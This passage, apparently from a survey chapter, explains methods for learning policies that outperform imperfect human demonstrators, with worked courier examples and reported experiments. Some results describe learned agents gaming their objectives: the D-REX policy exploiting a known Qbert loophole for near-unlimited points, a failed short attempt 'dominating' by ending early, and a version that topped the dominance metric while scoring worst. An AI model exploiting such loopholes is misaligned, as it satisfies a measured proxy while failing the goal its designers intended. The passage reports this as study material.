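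The learner with the worse teacher also drove more safely. To match the fast expert under a reward that counts only speed, a learner has to drive fast too, even though it then hits another car every two seconds. The learner with the bad expert didn't have to drive that fast to match its teacher. A guarantee of matching or beating the demonstrator under every reward can therefore pass on the demonstrator's priorities, even when the designer would have chosen different ones.

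### Doing without the expert, or trusting it more

The last row of the table comes from a version with no demonstrations, which sets the expert's totals to zero and maximizes the worst-case reward. In the simulator, the resulting policy drove as fast as it could without risking a collision. The result depends on where each feature's scale starts. In the courier example, every trip has more minutes than hard brakings, so the worst weights count only minutes. Q then ties with the best possible trip at 20, and both beat P at 28. Subtracting the couriers' averages reverses the order of P and Q. The demonstrations provide a reference point for each feature even when the learner ignores how the couriers traded one feature against another.

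In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) use the expert's policy to decide which rewards are plausible. They assume that this policy is within some distance ε of optimal, discard all reward weights that violate this assumption, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward over the remaining weights. Their example has two routes and two possible rewards. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second. The bottom route earns 90 under both. With ε set to 25, both rewards are plausible. Syed and Schapire's method returns the top route, since the bottom one would earn 10 less than the expert under the first reward. Huang and colleagues' method returns the bottom route because it earns 90 in the worst case, compared with 70 for the top route.

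The better answer depends on whether falling behind the expert or earning a low reward is the greater concern. Huang and colleagues' assumption also limits how far a system can surpass the expert. If the expert is within 25 of optimal under the true reward, no system can beat it by more than 25. For a task where machines far outperform people, ε would have to be large, and many more rewards would count as plausible.

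Their method is more useful for situations the expert never faced. In one experiment, the expert crossed a small grid with four types of terrain, and the learner then had to cross a larger grid with five. The expert's route left the weight of the fifth terrain unconstrained, so the adversary could make it as bad as the rules allowed, and the learner avoided that terrain completely. In a pole-balancing task with two unexplained blocks, the learner avoided both blocks until the researchers added a second expert who passed one of them safely. The learner is cautious in this way only if the designer has listed the new terrain or block as a feature. It would also avoid the fifth terrain even if that terrain were a harmless shortcut.

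### From the average to every demonstration

The game compares the learner with the expert's average totals, whereas Ziebart and colleagues compare it with each demonstration. In symbols, a system Pareto-dominates a demonstration if

f_k(system) ≤ f_k(demonstration) for every cost feature k.

This standard does not depend on the weights, because multiplying each inequality by any weight of zero or more and adding the results gives another valid inequality. In the theorems, the superhuman percentile γ is the probability that the system dominates a demonstration drawn from the whole population of human behaviour, including unrecorded behaviour.

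Training a system to maximise γ directly is hard because γ changes in jumps. One extra hard braking can turn dominance into failure, while a reduction from nine brakings to five may change nothing. Ziebart and colleagues therefore minimise subdominance, which measures how far the system is from dominating a demonstration by a comfortable margin. For one feature it is

max(0, α_k × [f_k(system) − f_k(demonstration)] + 1).

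The score is zero once the system is ahead by at least 1/α_k. A tie scores 1, and the score rises steadily as the system falls behind. The scores for several features can be combined by adding them up or by taking the largest.

Suppose the courier firm wants margins of ten minutes and one braking, so α is 0.1 for minutes and 1 for brakings. P is only two minutes faster than the 30-minute trip and scores 0.8 against it. It ties with the 40-minute trip on brakings and scores 1. It beats the 50-minute trip by at least the required margin on both measures and scores 0, for an average of 0.6. Q scores 3, 5 and 2, for an average of 3.33. Adding the 90-minute trip with ten hard brakings more than tripled Q's lead over the human average, but here both systems would score 0 against that trip, so neither would need to improve on it.

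Training starts from a guess at the cost weights and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the best behaviour for the current weights.
2. Find the support vectors, which are the demonstrations that this behaviour does not beat by the full margin on some feature.
3. Adjust each α_k, raising it when the behaviour beats a support vector on feature k and lowering it when the behaviour loses.
4. Raise the cost weight of each feature that has support vectors, so that the next round's behaviour does better on it.

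A penalty on large values of α favours wide margins. The system learns nothing from demonstrations it already beats by the full margin, so it learns mostly from the better ones.

### Two bounds on the superhuman percentile

A system that dominates all its training demonstrations may still lose to the next person. Ziebart and colleagues give two bounds on how often this happens. If n of the N demonstrations are support vectors, then on average over training sets

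γ ≥ 1 − n/N.

The proof works by removing one demonstration, retraining, and checking whether the new system dominates the omitted demonstration. If that demonstration was not a support vector, retraining gives the same system, which already dominated it. Only support vectors can cause failures, so with 100 demonstrations and seven support vectors, γ is at least 0.93 on average. This holds when training uses each demonstration's largest score. If training instead sums the scores, the bound applies to each feature separately, which is weaker than a bound on dominance across all features at once.

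The other bound uses the mean m and standard deviation s of the subdominance scores, provided m is less than 1:

γ ≥ 1 − 1/N − [(N² − 1)/N²] × s²/(1 − m)².

With 100 demonstrations and a mean and deviation both equal to 0.2, the last term is about 0.04/0.64 = 0.0625, so γ is at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.0625, or about 0.93. The bound holds because a system that does worse than a demonstration on any feature scores more than 1 against it. A version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its mean, then limits how often a new demonstration can produce such a score.

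The formula quickly stops being informative as the scores rise. For example, it is negative when the mean and deviation are both 0.5. It is also negative for P, even though P dominates all three recorded trips, because three trips with such varied scores are too little evidence for a claim about couriers in general. The theorem assumes that the scores are independent samples. Training selects behaviour that lowers the scores on the demonstrations it uses, so calculating m and s from other demonstrations would be safer.

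### The cursor study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on moving a computer cursor to a circular target. Twenty people each did 300 pointing tasks, 200 for training and 100 for testing. The features were sums over time of squared distance from the target, squared velocity and squared acceleration, each measured both along the line to the target and at right angles to it.

The learned behaviour dominated 78 per cent of the human movements in the test set. The comparison method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, finds the weights that make the recorded movements most probable, assuming that people are less likely to choose movements that score worse under those weights. The best behaviour under its weights dominated 50 per cent of the test movements. Removing the slowest movements from the training data raised this to at most 72 per cent.

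The same cleaning made subdominance minimisation slightly worse by removing support vectors that resembled the test data. Once the researchers removed 70 per cent of the training movements, the older method performed better. When they cleaned the test data in the same way, subdominance minimisation performed better at every level of cleaning. Its advantage thus depends on training demonstrations that represent the people the system has to outperform.

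The study used real people, whereas most earlier work on demonstrations of mixed quality used computer-generated behaviour. But the researchers chose the features, and a person pointing at a target may care only about speed and accuracy. The remaining 22 per cent of movements were better than the system's on at least one feature, but not necessarily better overall.

### Behaviour that demonstrators would accept

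Shah and colleagues extended the method to tasks where computing the best behaviour for given weights is impractical. Their method uses subdominance directly as the cost in reinforcement learning, so it does not need to learn cost weights. It can also compare short portions of a trip, so it can learn from a good landing at the end of a poor flight.

In their satisficing model, each demonstrator has a private cost function and accepts any behaviour whose cost is below some threshold. The demonstration itself was acceptable, so anything that dominates it is acceptable too, and the learner doesn't need to know the threshold. They prove the same support-vector bound for the share of demonstrators who would accept the system, provided the feature totals that policies can achieve form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two achievable totals is also achievable.

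Shah and colleagues trained on 100 computer-generated demonstrations for each of five simulated tasks. Human demonstrations rarely dominate one another, so a raw percentile can look unimpressive. They therefore divide the system's rate of dominance by the rate at which one randomly chosen demonstration dominates another. Among the three couriers, one dominates the other in two of the six ordered pairs, so P's 100 per cent would become a relative rate of 3. The table compares the main version of their method with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) on the tasks' true scores, which were not available to either method.

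| Task | Demonstrations' average score | Subdominance: score | Subdominance: relative rate | GAIL: score | GAIL: relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 116 | 198 | 2.64 | 200 | 2.24 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 268 | 1.03 | 256 | 0.00 |
| Hopping robot | 858 | 1,470 | 1.63 | 601 | 6.40 |
| Running robot | 686 | 1,591 | 1.93 | 1,595 | 3.99 |
| Walking robot | 891 | 1,688 | 1.44 | 489 | 0.00 |

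Subdominance minimisation beat the average demonstration on all five tasks, and it dominated demonstrations more often than they dominated each other. The GAIL columns show that a method can do well on dominance and badly on score, or the reverse. On the hopping robot, GAIL had by far the highest relative rate but scored less than the average demonstration. On the lunar lander, it scored more than twice the average but dominated no demonstrations.

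With demonstrations from non-expert human players, the main version of the new method scored 193 on the lunar lander, against the players' average of 173. This 20-point lead is small, given that the players' scores had a standard deviation of 118 and the best was 303. All the earlier methods and three of the four other versions of the new method scored below zero, and the remaining version scored 6.

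### What dominance leaves out

Dominance covers only the features that the designer supplies. Shah and colleagues give an example with one feature, which adds a cost of 10 for every step that does not reach the goal. A person takes four such steps before succeeding, for a total cost of 40, and a slower policy takes six, for a total of 60. A third policy takes two steps and then fails. The failure counts as one more step, so its total is only 30. The failed attempt dominates the human demonstration because it ended early. To prevent this, Shah and colleagues add a fixed cost for the missing steps of any short attempt.

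Something similar may have happened in their own results. One version of the method learned its features from judgments about which demonstrations were acceptable. On the lunar lander, it dominated demonstrations on the original features at 2.24 times the reference rate, the highest of any method. A firm that monitored only the dominance rate would have chosen this version, even though its average score of −269 was the lowest among the versions of the new method.

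In fairness tasks, the missing feature may be a kind of unfairness that nobody measured. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier will be "oblivious" to any fairness concept outside the chosen measures. They also assume that the human decisions were well-intentioned but noisy. If those decisions were seriously unfair, a system could beat them on every measure and still be unfair.

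Adding features protects against omissions but makes dominance harder to achieve. Suppose a system beats 95 per cent of people on each feature and the results on different features are independent. With ten features it dominates about 60 per cent of people, and with 50 features about 8 per cent. Sometimes dominating everyone is impossible. If one courier takes 18 minutes by driving aggressively and another takes an hour but never brakes hard, there may be no trip that matches the first on time and the second on braking. Minimising subdominance still produces a compromise in such cases, but γ can be low even for the best possible system.

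P and the best possible trip both dominate all the recorded couriers, as would a ten-minute trip through a new tunnel, so all three would get the maximum γ of 1. Memarrast and colleagues compared classifiers with 50 sets of reference decisions on a dataset of 6,172 people that researchers use to test predictions of reoffending. The reference decisions came from an existing algorithm standing in for human judges. With no noise added to the data, their classifier and an older method both dominated all 50 sets. The older method had the lower error rate, 34.6 per cent against 36.7, and was better on two of the three fairness measures. A superhuman percentile of 100 per cent therefore did not show which classifier was better, or that both were wrong about a third of the time.

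The game value does not have this ceiling, because it measures the size of the lead, though only on the learner's weakest feature. Like γ, it does not bound how far the system can fall short of the best possible policy.

### Restricting what counts as a correct answer

For many tasks, nobody can list features with known signs. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct written solutions, and measurements such as length would be poor evidence of whether a solution is right. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the features with a finite class of possible rewards, in effect different rules for marking answers. The learner knows the class but not which rule is true. It sees one demonstrated answer to each training question and never receives a mark for its own answers.

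Theories of imitation more often assume that the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to a small class of policies. For written solutions, this would mean modelling how a particular student chooses between correct proofs, down to the wording. Joshi and colleagues argue that modelling what makes a solution correct is enough, and they prove that this is a strictly weaker assumption when the demonstrator is optimal.

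Under the changed assumption, training can fail if it teaches a model to give the demonstrated answers the highest probability, which is how companies usually train language models on examples. Suppose each question has two possible answers, A and B. One marking rule accepts only A, and another accepts both. If the first rule is the true one, every demonstration is A. But the second rule also fits all the demonstrations, so a model trained this way may answer B to a new question. With enough possible questions, it can be wrong almost every time, however many examples it has seen.

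Joshi and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by giving every marking rule a weight, initially equal. For each question it gives the answer with the most weight behind it, and then sees the demonstrated answer. If the demonstrator is always correct, it updates the weights as follows:

- A rule that rejects the demonstrated answer gets a weight of zero.
- A rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own answer has its weight doubled.
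- A rule that accepts both answers keeps its weight.

Doubling works even though the learner does not know whether its own answer was wrong, because the total weight never grows. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the rules that lose their weight had at least as much as the rules that double. The true rule's weight doubles every time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the initial total, so M is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, while a simple majority vote among the rules that fit the demonstrations can make more than 500.

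For demonstrators who make mistakes, Joshi and colleagues use gentler updates. With m demonstrations and a class R of possible rewards, the learner's value falls below the demonstrator's by an amount of order

√(Δ log|R| / m) + log|R| / m,

where Δ is a limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. The bound applies at once to every reward in the class under which the demonstrator is within that limit. As Joshi and colleagues point out, their method closely resembles Syed and Schapire's, with each possible reward treated as a feature. Their main improvement is that an optimal demonstrator makes the first term disappear, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m.

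If the demonstrator is always right, this guarantees near-perfect answers. If the demonstrator is right 80 per cent of the time, it guarantees slightly under 80 per cent accuracy, even if the learner does much better.

A system can outperform its demonstrator more easily if it can give several answers to each question. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) study systems that return several answers and receive the reward of the best one. They show that returning even two answers reduces the number of demonstrations required from the order of 1/ε² to the order of 1/ε, however poor the demonstrator is. For an ε of 0.01, this is a reduction from roughly 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants and the size of the reward class.

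Their explanation uses a question with two possible answers, where the demonstrator gives the right one 52 per cent of the time. A learner that returns one answer needs many demonstrations to work out which one the demonstrator gives slightly more often, while a learner that returns both is certain to include the right one. The improvement to 1/ε also holds when the learner has to match the demonstrator under every reward in the class at once.

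In this example, the system scores 100 per cent against the demonstrator's 52 without having learned which answer is right. The system gives two answers and is scored on the better one, while the demonstrator gives only one. This scoring is fair when a computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, because the user then gets the right answer. Otherwise, someone has to choose between the two answers, and a person who is right only 52 per cent of the time may not choose much better than chance.

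## Inferring the goal from ranked or imperfect demonstrations

A system can also surpass a demonstrator by working out what they were trying to do and then doing it better. For example, a courier who takes a wrong turn still wants to reach the address, and a system that infers the address can skip the detour.

Inverse reinforcement learning can produce a system that outperforms its demonstrator only if it allows for the demonstrator's mistakes. If it assumes the demonstrator is optimal, it infers a reward under which no behaviour scores higher than the demonstrator's, so training a system on that reward gives it no incentive to improve on the demonstrations. To leave room for improvement, researchers have to decide which parts of the behaviour were mistakes and which reflected the demonstrator's preferences.

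### Telling a goal from a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine a person's goal. They model a person as a reward, which represents the goal, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. For any reward, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour observed. A courier who took 50 minutes and braked hard five times may want quick, smooth trips and drive badly, or may want long, jerky trips and drive well.

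If people were optimal, observing them in enough different environments would narrow down the reward. Watching a fallible person for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward fits such a person's behaviour, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They combine this with an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy a system follows, its shortfall under some reward that fits the behaviour is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

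Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any that fit:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
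- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to include. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible reward from its reverse, because a program can reverse both the reward and the planner's aim with very little extra code. A system trained on the reversed reward would pursue the worst outcome, and a more capable system would come closer to it.

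These proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanations people would accept are longer than the absurd ones, because a realistic account of a person has to specify how much each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about reversed rewards does not depend on this conjecture.

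People guess each other's goals, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make. They call these assumptions normative because they could not be learned from any amount of observation.

A designer can build in such an assumption directly. The method in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) starts with a rough guess at the cost function. It then looks for a cost close to the guess, and for a policy that is optimal under the learned cost and does at least as well under it as the expert. Because the policy and the expert are compared using the learned cost, a policy based on a poor guess could beat the expert under that cost and still do worse under the true one.

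### Learning from a ranking

Rankings are another source of outside information. A person who cannot write down a reward, or perform the task well, may still be able to tell which of two demonstrations is better. Suppose the courier firm's dispatcher prefers the 40-minute trip with two hard brakings to the 30-minute trip with four. If a trip's penalty is its length in minutes plus w for each hard braking, the dispatcher's w must be more than five. System P, with 28 minutes and two brakings, has a lower penalty than system Q, with 20 minutes and six brakings, whenever w is more than two. The dispatcher has therefore shown that P is the better system without seeing either of them drive. The opposite preference would have shown only that w is less than five, which is not enough to determine whether P or Q is better.

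Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. A neural network assigns a reward to each observation, such as a few frames of a video game, and adds up the rewards over a demonstration. If R_i and R_j are the totals for two demonstrations, the network's prediction is

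P(j is better than i) = exp(R_j) / [exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)],

and training minimises

loss = − Σ log P(the higher-ranked demonstration is better),

summed over all ranked pairs. If the network gives the better demonstration a total two points higher, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it gives the better one a total two points lower, the pair adds 2.13. A reward of zero everywhere predicts 0.5 for every pair and adds 0.69 each time, so training moves away from it.

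Brown and colleagues aim to learn a reward that explains the ranking, whereas earlier methods learned one that justified the demonstrations. Even the top-ranked demonstration need not be optimal under the learned reward, so a system trained on this reward can outperform that demonstration.

A ranking also rules out more possible rewards than knowing only the best behaviour does. Suppose a demonstrator always takes the best of three roads. A reward that treats the other two as equally bad fits this behaviour, even if one is slightly slower and the other ends in a river. If the best road closes, a learner with that reward has no basis for choosing between the other two, but a learner given a ranking of all three would take the slower road.

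For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Brown and colleagues measure reward ambiguity as the volume of the set of weights that fit the evidence. Each comparison between two demonstrations cuts off part of this set. If the cuts were random, each would remove about half of the wrong weights that remained, and seven comparisons would remove more than 99 per cent. They acknowledge that nobody can choose cuts at random in practice. Comparisons between similar demonstrations tend to cut in nearly the same place, so they remove much less.

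### Making a ranking out of noise

Many collections of demonstrations come without a ranking. Brown and colleagues designed D-REX to produce one automatically:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the copy at several noise levels. At a level of 0.25, it takes a random action a quarter of the time and its own choice otherwise.
3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
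4. Fit a reward to this ranking with the T-REX loss.
5. Train a new policy on that reward.

The Atari experiments used five noise levels, from 2 per cent random actions to 100 per cent, with 20 runs at each. The method assumes that the copy of the demonstrator plays better than chance and that noise makes it worse, and average scores did fall fairly steadily as noise increased. Anything that becomes more common as noise increases is probably bad, and anything that stays equally common probably doesn't matter.

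A courier system that made random turns would probably take longer and brake hard more often. D-REX could learn from this that both are bad, whereas Syed and Schapire's method needs the designer to know this in advance. But if the lower-ranked trips are worse on both features, any positive penalty for hard braking fits the ranking, so it would give the firm little help in choosing between P and Q.

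The demonstrations for both methods came mostly from partly trained programs. For T-REX, the researchers ranked 12 playthroughs by their true scores, then hid the scores from the network that learned the reward. The table gives the average for the best of three training runs, which somewhat overstates the performance of both methods.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
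|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and D-REX in six of seven. These results were striking in 2019 because neither method used the score to train its final policy. The largest lead, in Qbert, is the weakest evidence that the methods recovered the goal. T-REX's learned reward tracked the true score poorly in that game, but its policy learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. D-REX's policy used a known loophole in Qbert that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, T-REX's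 reward favoured long, close games.

In simulation, T-REX made a running robot and a hopping robot travel further than in the best demonstration, but it fell short with a four-legged robot when the demonstrations were better. D-REX beat the best demonstration by 418 per cent with the running robot and by 77 per cent with the hopping robot. However, generative adversarial imitation learning scored 2,700 on the hopping robot, against 2,072 for D-REX, although it is designed only to match the demonstrator.

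T-REX tolerated imperfect rankings. With the hopping robot, it still worked well when about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. The workers' majority choices agreed with the true scores on 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and systems trained on those choices beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. When trained on recordings of novice players, ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best of them in three of five games.

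### When improvement is certain

According to Brown and colleagues' theorem, the system must outperform the demonstrations on average if

V(best) − V(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor, so a reward that arrives one step later counts only γ times as much. (The superhuman percentile, also written γ, is a separate quantity.) The reward error ‖ε‖ is the largest difference between the learned and true rewards in any situation. The policy error ε_Φ is the largest difference, on any one feature, between the trained policy's total and the truly best policy's total.

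With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 and a policy error of 0.1, the right-hand side is

0.1 + (2 × 0.01)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3,

so the demonstrator's shortfall must exceed 0.3. The proof bounds the system's own shortfall by the same number. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most one, so the difference in features can cost at most 0.1. The learned reward may also understate the best policy's reward by 0.01 at every step and overstate the system's by as much. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of steps counts as ten full steps, so these errors can cost at most 2 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.2.

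The theorem guarantees less when the demonstrator is better. If the demonstrator is only 0.05 short of optimal, the reward error would have to be below 0.0025 for the guarantee to apply, even if the policy error were zero, and the system's lead could never exceed 0.05. However, if the errors stay the same, the limit on the system's own shortfall is 0.3 whether the demonstrator is excellent or poor.

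The reward error is hard to check because it covers situations that only a better-than-human policy reaches. Brown and colleagues could compare their learned rewards with the true score on play much better than the demonstrations because Atari games keep score. The policy error is no easier to check, since it compares the system with a best policy that nobody has. It drops out if training finds the best possible policy for the learned reward, because that policy collects at least as much learned reward as the truly best policy. The threshold in the example then falls to 0.2, which comes entirely from the reward error and cannot be reduced by better training.

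### Declaring how far each demonstrator falls short

Rankings are less useful when demonstrators are equally good at different things. One courier may know the north of the city and another the south, with nothing to choose between them overall. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask instead for a number for each demonstrator, the most by which that person could fall short of the best possible policy. A reward r belongs to their feasible reward set if

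V_r(best policy for r) − V_r(demonstrator k) ≤ ε_k for every k,

where V_r is value under r and ε_k is demonstrator k's declared shortfall. An earlier method used similar limits but also needed one optimal expert, which this one does not.

Suppose a simulator shows the courier firm that the best possible trip takes 20 minutes with one hard braking. The driver who took 30 minutes and braked hard four times falls short by 10 + 3w, where w is the weight of one hard braking in minutes. If the firm sets the maximum shortfall at 25, w can be at most five. The limit also rules out the reversed reward, because a driver who wanted long, jerky trips could have driven around all day, so the shortfall would be more than 25. Adding a demonstrator either narrows the set of possible rewards or leaves it unchanged.

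Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how well the set recovers the right rewards. Both limit a quantity they call the gap, which is the largest shortfall that the truly optimal policy has under any reward in the set. One bound applies when the demonstrators, alone or in some mixture, behave almost optimally:

gap ≤ distance from the mixture to the optimal policy + the mixture's average declared shortfall.

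The distance is the sum of the differences in how often the two policies take each action in each situation. If a mixture is at a distance of 0.05 and has an average declared shortfall of 0.02, the gap is at most 0.07.

The other bound applies even if every demonstrator is poor, provided that together they cover enough of the task. For every wrong reward under which the truly optimal policy falls more than δ short, some demonstrator must be within δ of their declared limit under a correct reward. Changing from the correct reward to the wrong one must also favour the optimal policy over this demonstrator. The demonstrator then exceeds the limit under the wrong reward, which removes that reward from the set. With every such reward removed, the gap is at most δ. A group of couriers who each know a different shortcut might meet this condition together.

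A small gap does not guarantee that a system trained on a reward from the set will perform well. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it adds nothing to the gap, and no declared shortfall can exclude it. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward in the set that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a clearly worse policy, such as a language model before fine-tuning.

They also prove that two common alternatives can remain wrong by a constant amount even when the first bound is arbitrarily small. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning fails in an example with two actions, where one good demonstrator nearly always takes the right action and many bad ones always take the wrong one. With enough bad demonstrators, the reward that makes the data most probable favours the wrong action, even if the method treats those demonstrators as less reliable.

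The T-REX loss fails in an example with three actions. A good demonstrator takes the best action, two mediocre ones nearly always take another, and a bad one takes the third. The ranking places the good and mediocre demonstrators above the bad one but doesn't compare the good demonstrator with the mediocre ones. Two of the three comparisons involve mediocre demonstrators, so the loss is lowest when their usual action gets all the reward. This is weak evidence against rankings, because one comparison between the good demonstrator and a mediocre one would make the loss favour the best action. The feasible-set method also receives a declared shortfall of zero for the good demonstrator, which effectively identifies the best action.

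The experiments are more informative because most of them include no optimal demonstrator. Kim and colleagues built a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts, and measured how far the optimal policy for each learned reward fell short. When each demonstrator knew one portal, increasing the number of demonstrators from one to 20 reduced the shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043 under the feasible-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 under the maximum entropy method. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002 under the feasible-set method and from 0.594 to 0.330 under the maximum entropy method.

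In the other experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and made dummy calls in place of the others. When trained on one demonstrator, the model scored the correct answer higher than one with at most one mistake 64 per cent of the time. With all five demonstrators, this rose to 75 per cent. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent that a constant reward would achieve. They did not train a model to answer the problems, so this result only measures the ability to recognise good answers.

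All of this requires someone who can state the shortfalls. If they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and how far the learned reward violates the limits. But measuring validation performance requires some other way to judge quality, and a firm with a good one would have less need to infer a reward.

A declared shortfall that is too small removes the true reward from the set. Suppose w is really five, and a new tunnel makes it possible to finish the trip in ten minutes without hard braking. The 30-minute driver now falls short by 20 + 4w, or 40. If the firm updates its simulator but keeps the old figure of 25, w can be at most 1.25. At those values of w, Q ranks above P, although P is really better by 12 units. Nothing in this driver's data would reveal the mistake. If the firm also kept 25 for the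 40-minute driver, whose shortfall is now 30 + 2w, no value of w would satisfy both limits, and the empty set would at least reveal an error.

People usually judge performance against the best they have seen. If machines could do much better than that, the shortfalls people declare will be too small by the gap between the best known performance and the best possible one. Declaring a very large shortfall keeps the true reward in the set, but it also keeps many false ones. It can also make the coverage bound useless, because that bound requires declared shortfalls to be nearly exact.

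### Putting a probability on the shortfall

A Bayesian method gives each reward a probability instead of only ruling some out. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use these probabilities to bound the shortfall of any policy, however the designer obtained it:

1. Start with a prior, which gives equal probability to all feature weights whose absolute values sum to one.
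2. Update it with the demonstrations, using a model in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × the action's value). The number β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions.
3. Draw many rewards from the updated distribution, called the posterior.
4. For each reward, find the best policy and calculate how far the policy under test falls short of it.
5. Sort these shortfalls and report a high percentile, with an allowance for the limited number of draws. For 95 per cent confidence in the 95th percentile, with 1,000 draws, this is the 961st smallest.

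Suppose the courier firm's posterior gives a 95 per cent probability that w is at most 10. P falls short of the best possible trip by 8 + w, and Q by 5w. So with 95 per cent probability, P's shortfall is at most 18 and Q's is at most 50. Unlike a matching guarantee, these limits are relative to the best possible trip.

Brown and Niekum tested the method on simulated driving, using one demonstration in which the car avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. They compared their bound with a worst-case bound, which takes the largest difference in feature totals between the policy and the demonstration.

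| Policy | Collisions | Bayesian bound on shortfall | Worst-case bound on shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy spends more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. The Bayesian bound ranks the policies correctly because rewards that weight lanes so heavily are improbable, given how the demonstrator drove. On small navigation tasks, the 95 per cent Bayesian bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, while a bound based on Syed and Schapire's analysis would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to get as low. The Bayesian bound held in 98 per cent of trials across the numbers of demonstrations tested. The demonstrators in these trials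 were optimal, however, so no system could have surpassed them.

Brown and Niekum tested their bounds with a demonstrator that acted at random 20 per cent of the time. The results depended on β, which sets how rare the model assumes mistakes to be. With β above one and up to ten, the bounds were accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound. With β at 50, they were often lower than the true shortfall, because the model assumed mistakes were very rare and so treated random actions as strong evidence that those actions were good. Brown and Niekum left open how to choose β for a particular person.

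Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many demonstrations a learner needs before its policy is probably approximately correct, meaning that its shortfall is at most ε with posterior probability of at least 1 − δ. The learner requests demonstrations in the situations where the expert's behaviour would reveal most about whether its own current choices are right, nearly right or wrong. Because the expert sometimes takes inferior actions, the learner can achieve a higher expected return than the expert.

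Their theorem bounds the expected number of demonstrations at about 1.5 trillion for an environment with 100 situations, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a β of 4, and ε and δ both equal to 0.1. In practice the method needs far fewer. On random grids of 100 squares, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited squares met the criterion by the 50th question. The theorem shows that the process ends, but its bound is too loose to help plan how many demonstrations to collect.

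The probability in these guarantees is a posterior probability, so it is only as reliable as the prior and the model of human error. Both methods also assume that the learner knows, or can simulate, what every action leads to. Bajgar and colleagues assume in addition that β is known, and their model treats errors as random, with mistakes less likely the more reward they lose. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people make systematic errors, which distort an inference that assumes errors are random.

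Suppose a courier can take an old road in 30 minutes with no hard braking, or a bypass in 20 minutes with two hard brakings. The true penalty for each hard braking is one unit, the same as for a minute of travel, so the bypass is better by eight units. The courier's map is out of date, and they take the old road nine times out of ten. A learner that assumes random errors with β equal to one will conclude that the old road is better by about 2.2 units, which implies a penalty of about 6.1 per hard braking. As recordings accumulate, the posterior concentrates around that penalty. The bound on the loss of a system that always takes the old road then shrinks towards zero, although the system still loses eight units on every trip.

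## Preference learning and the limits of human judgment

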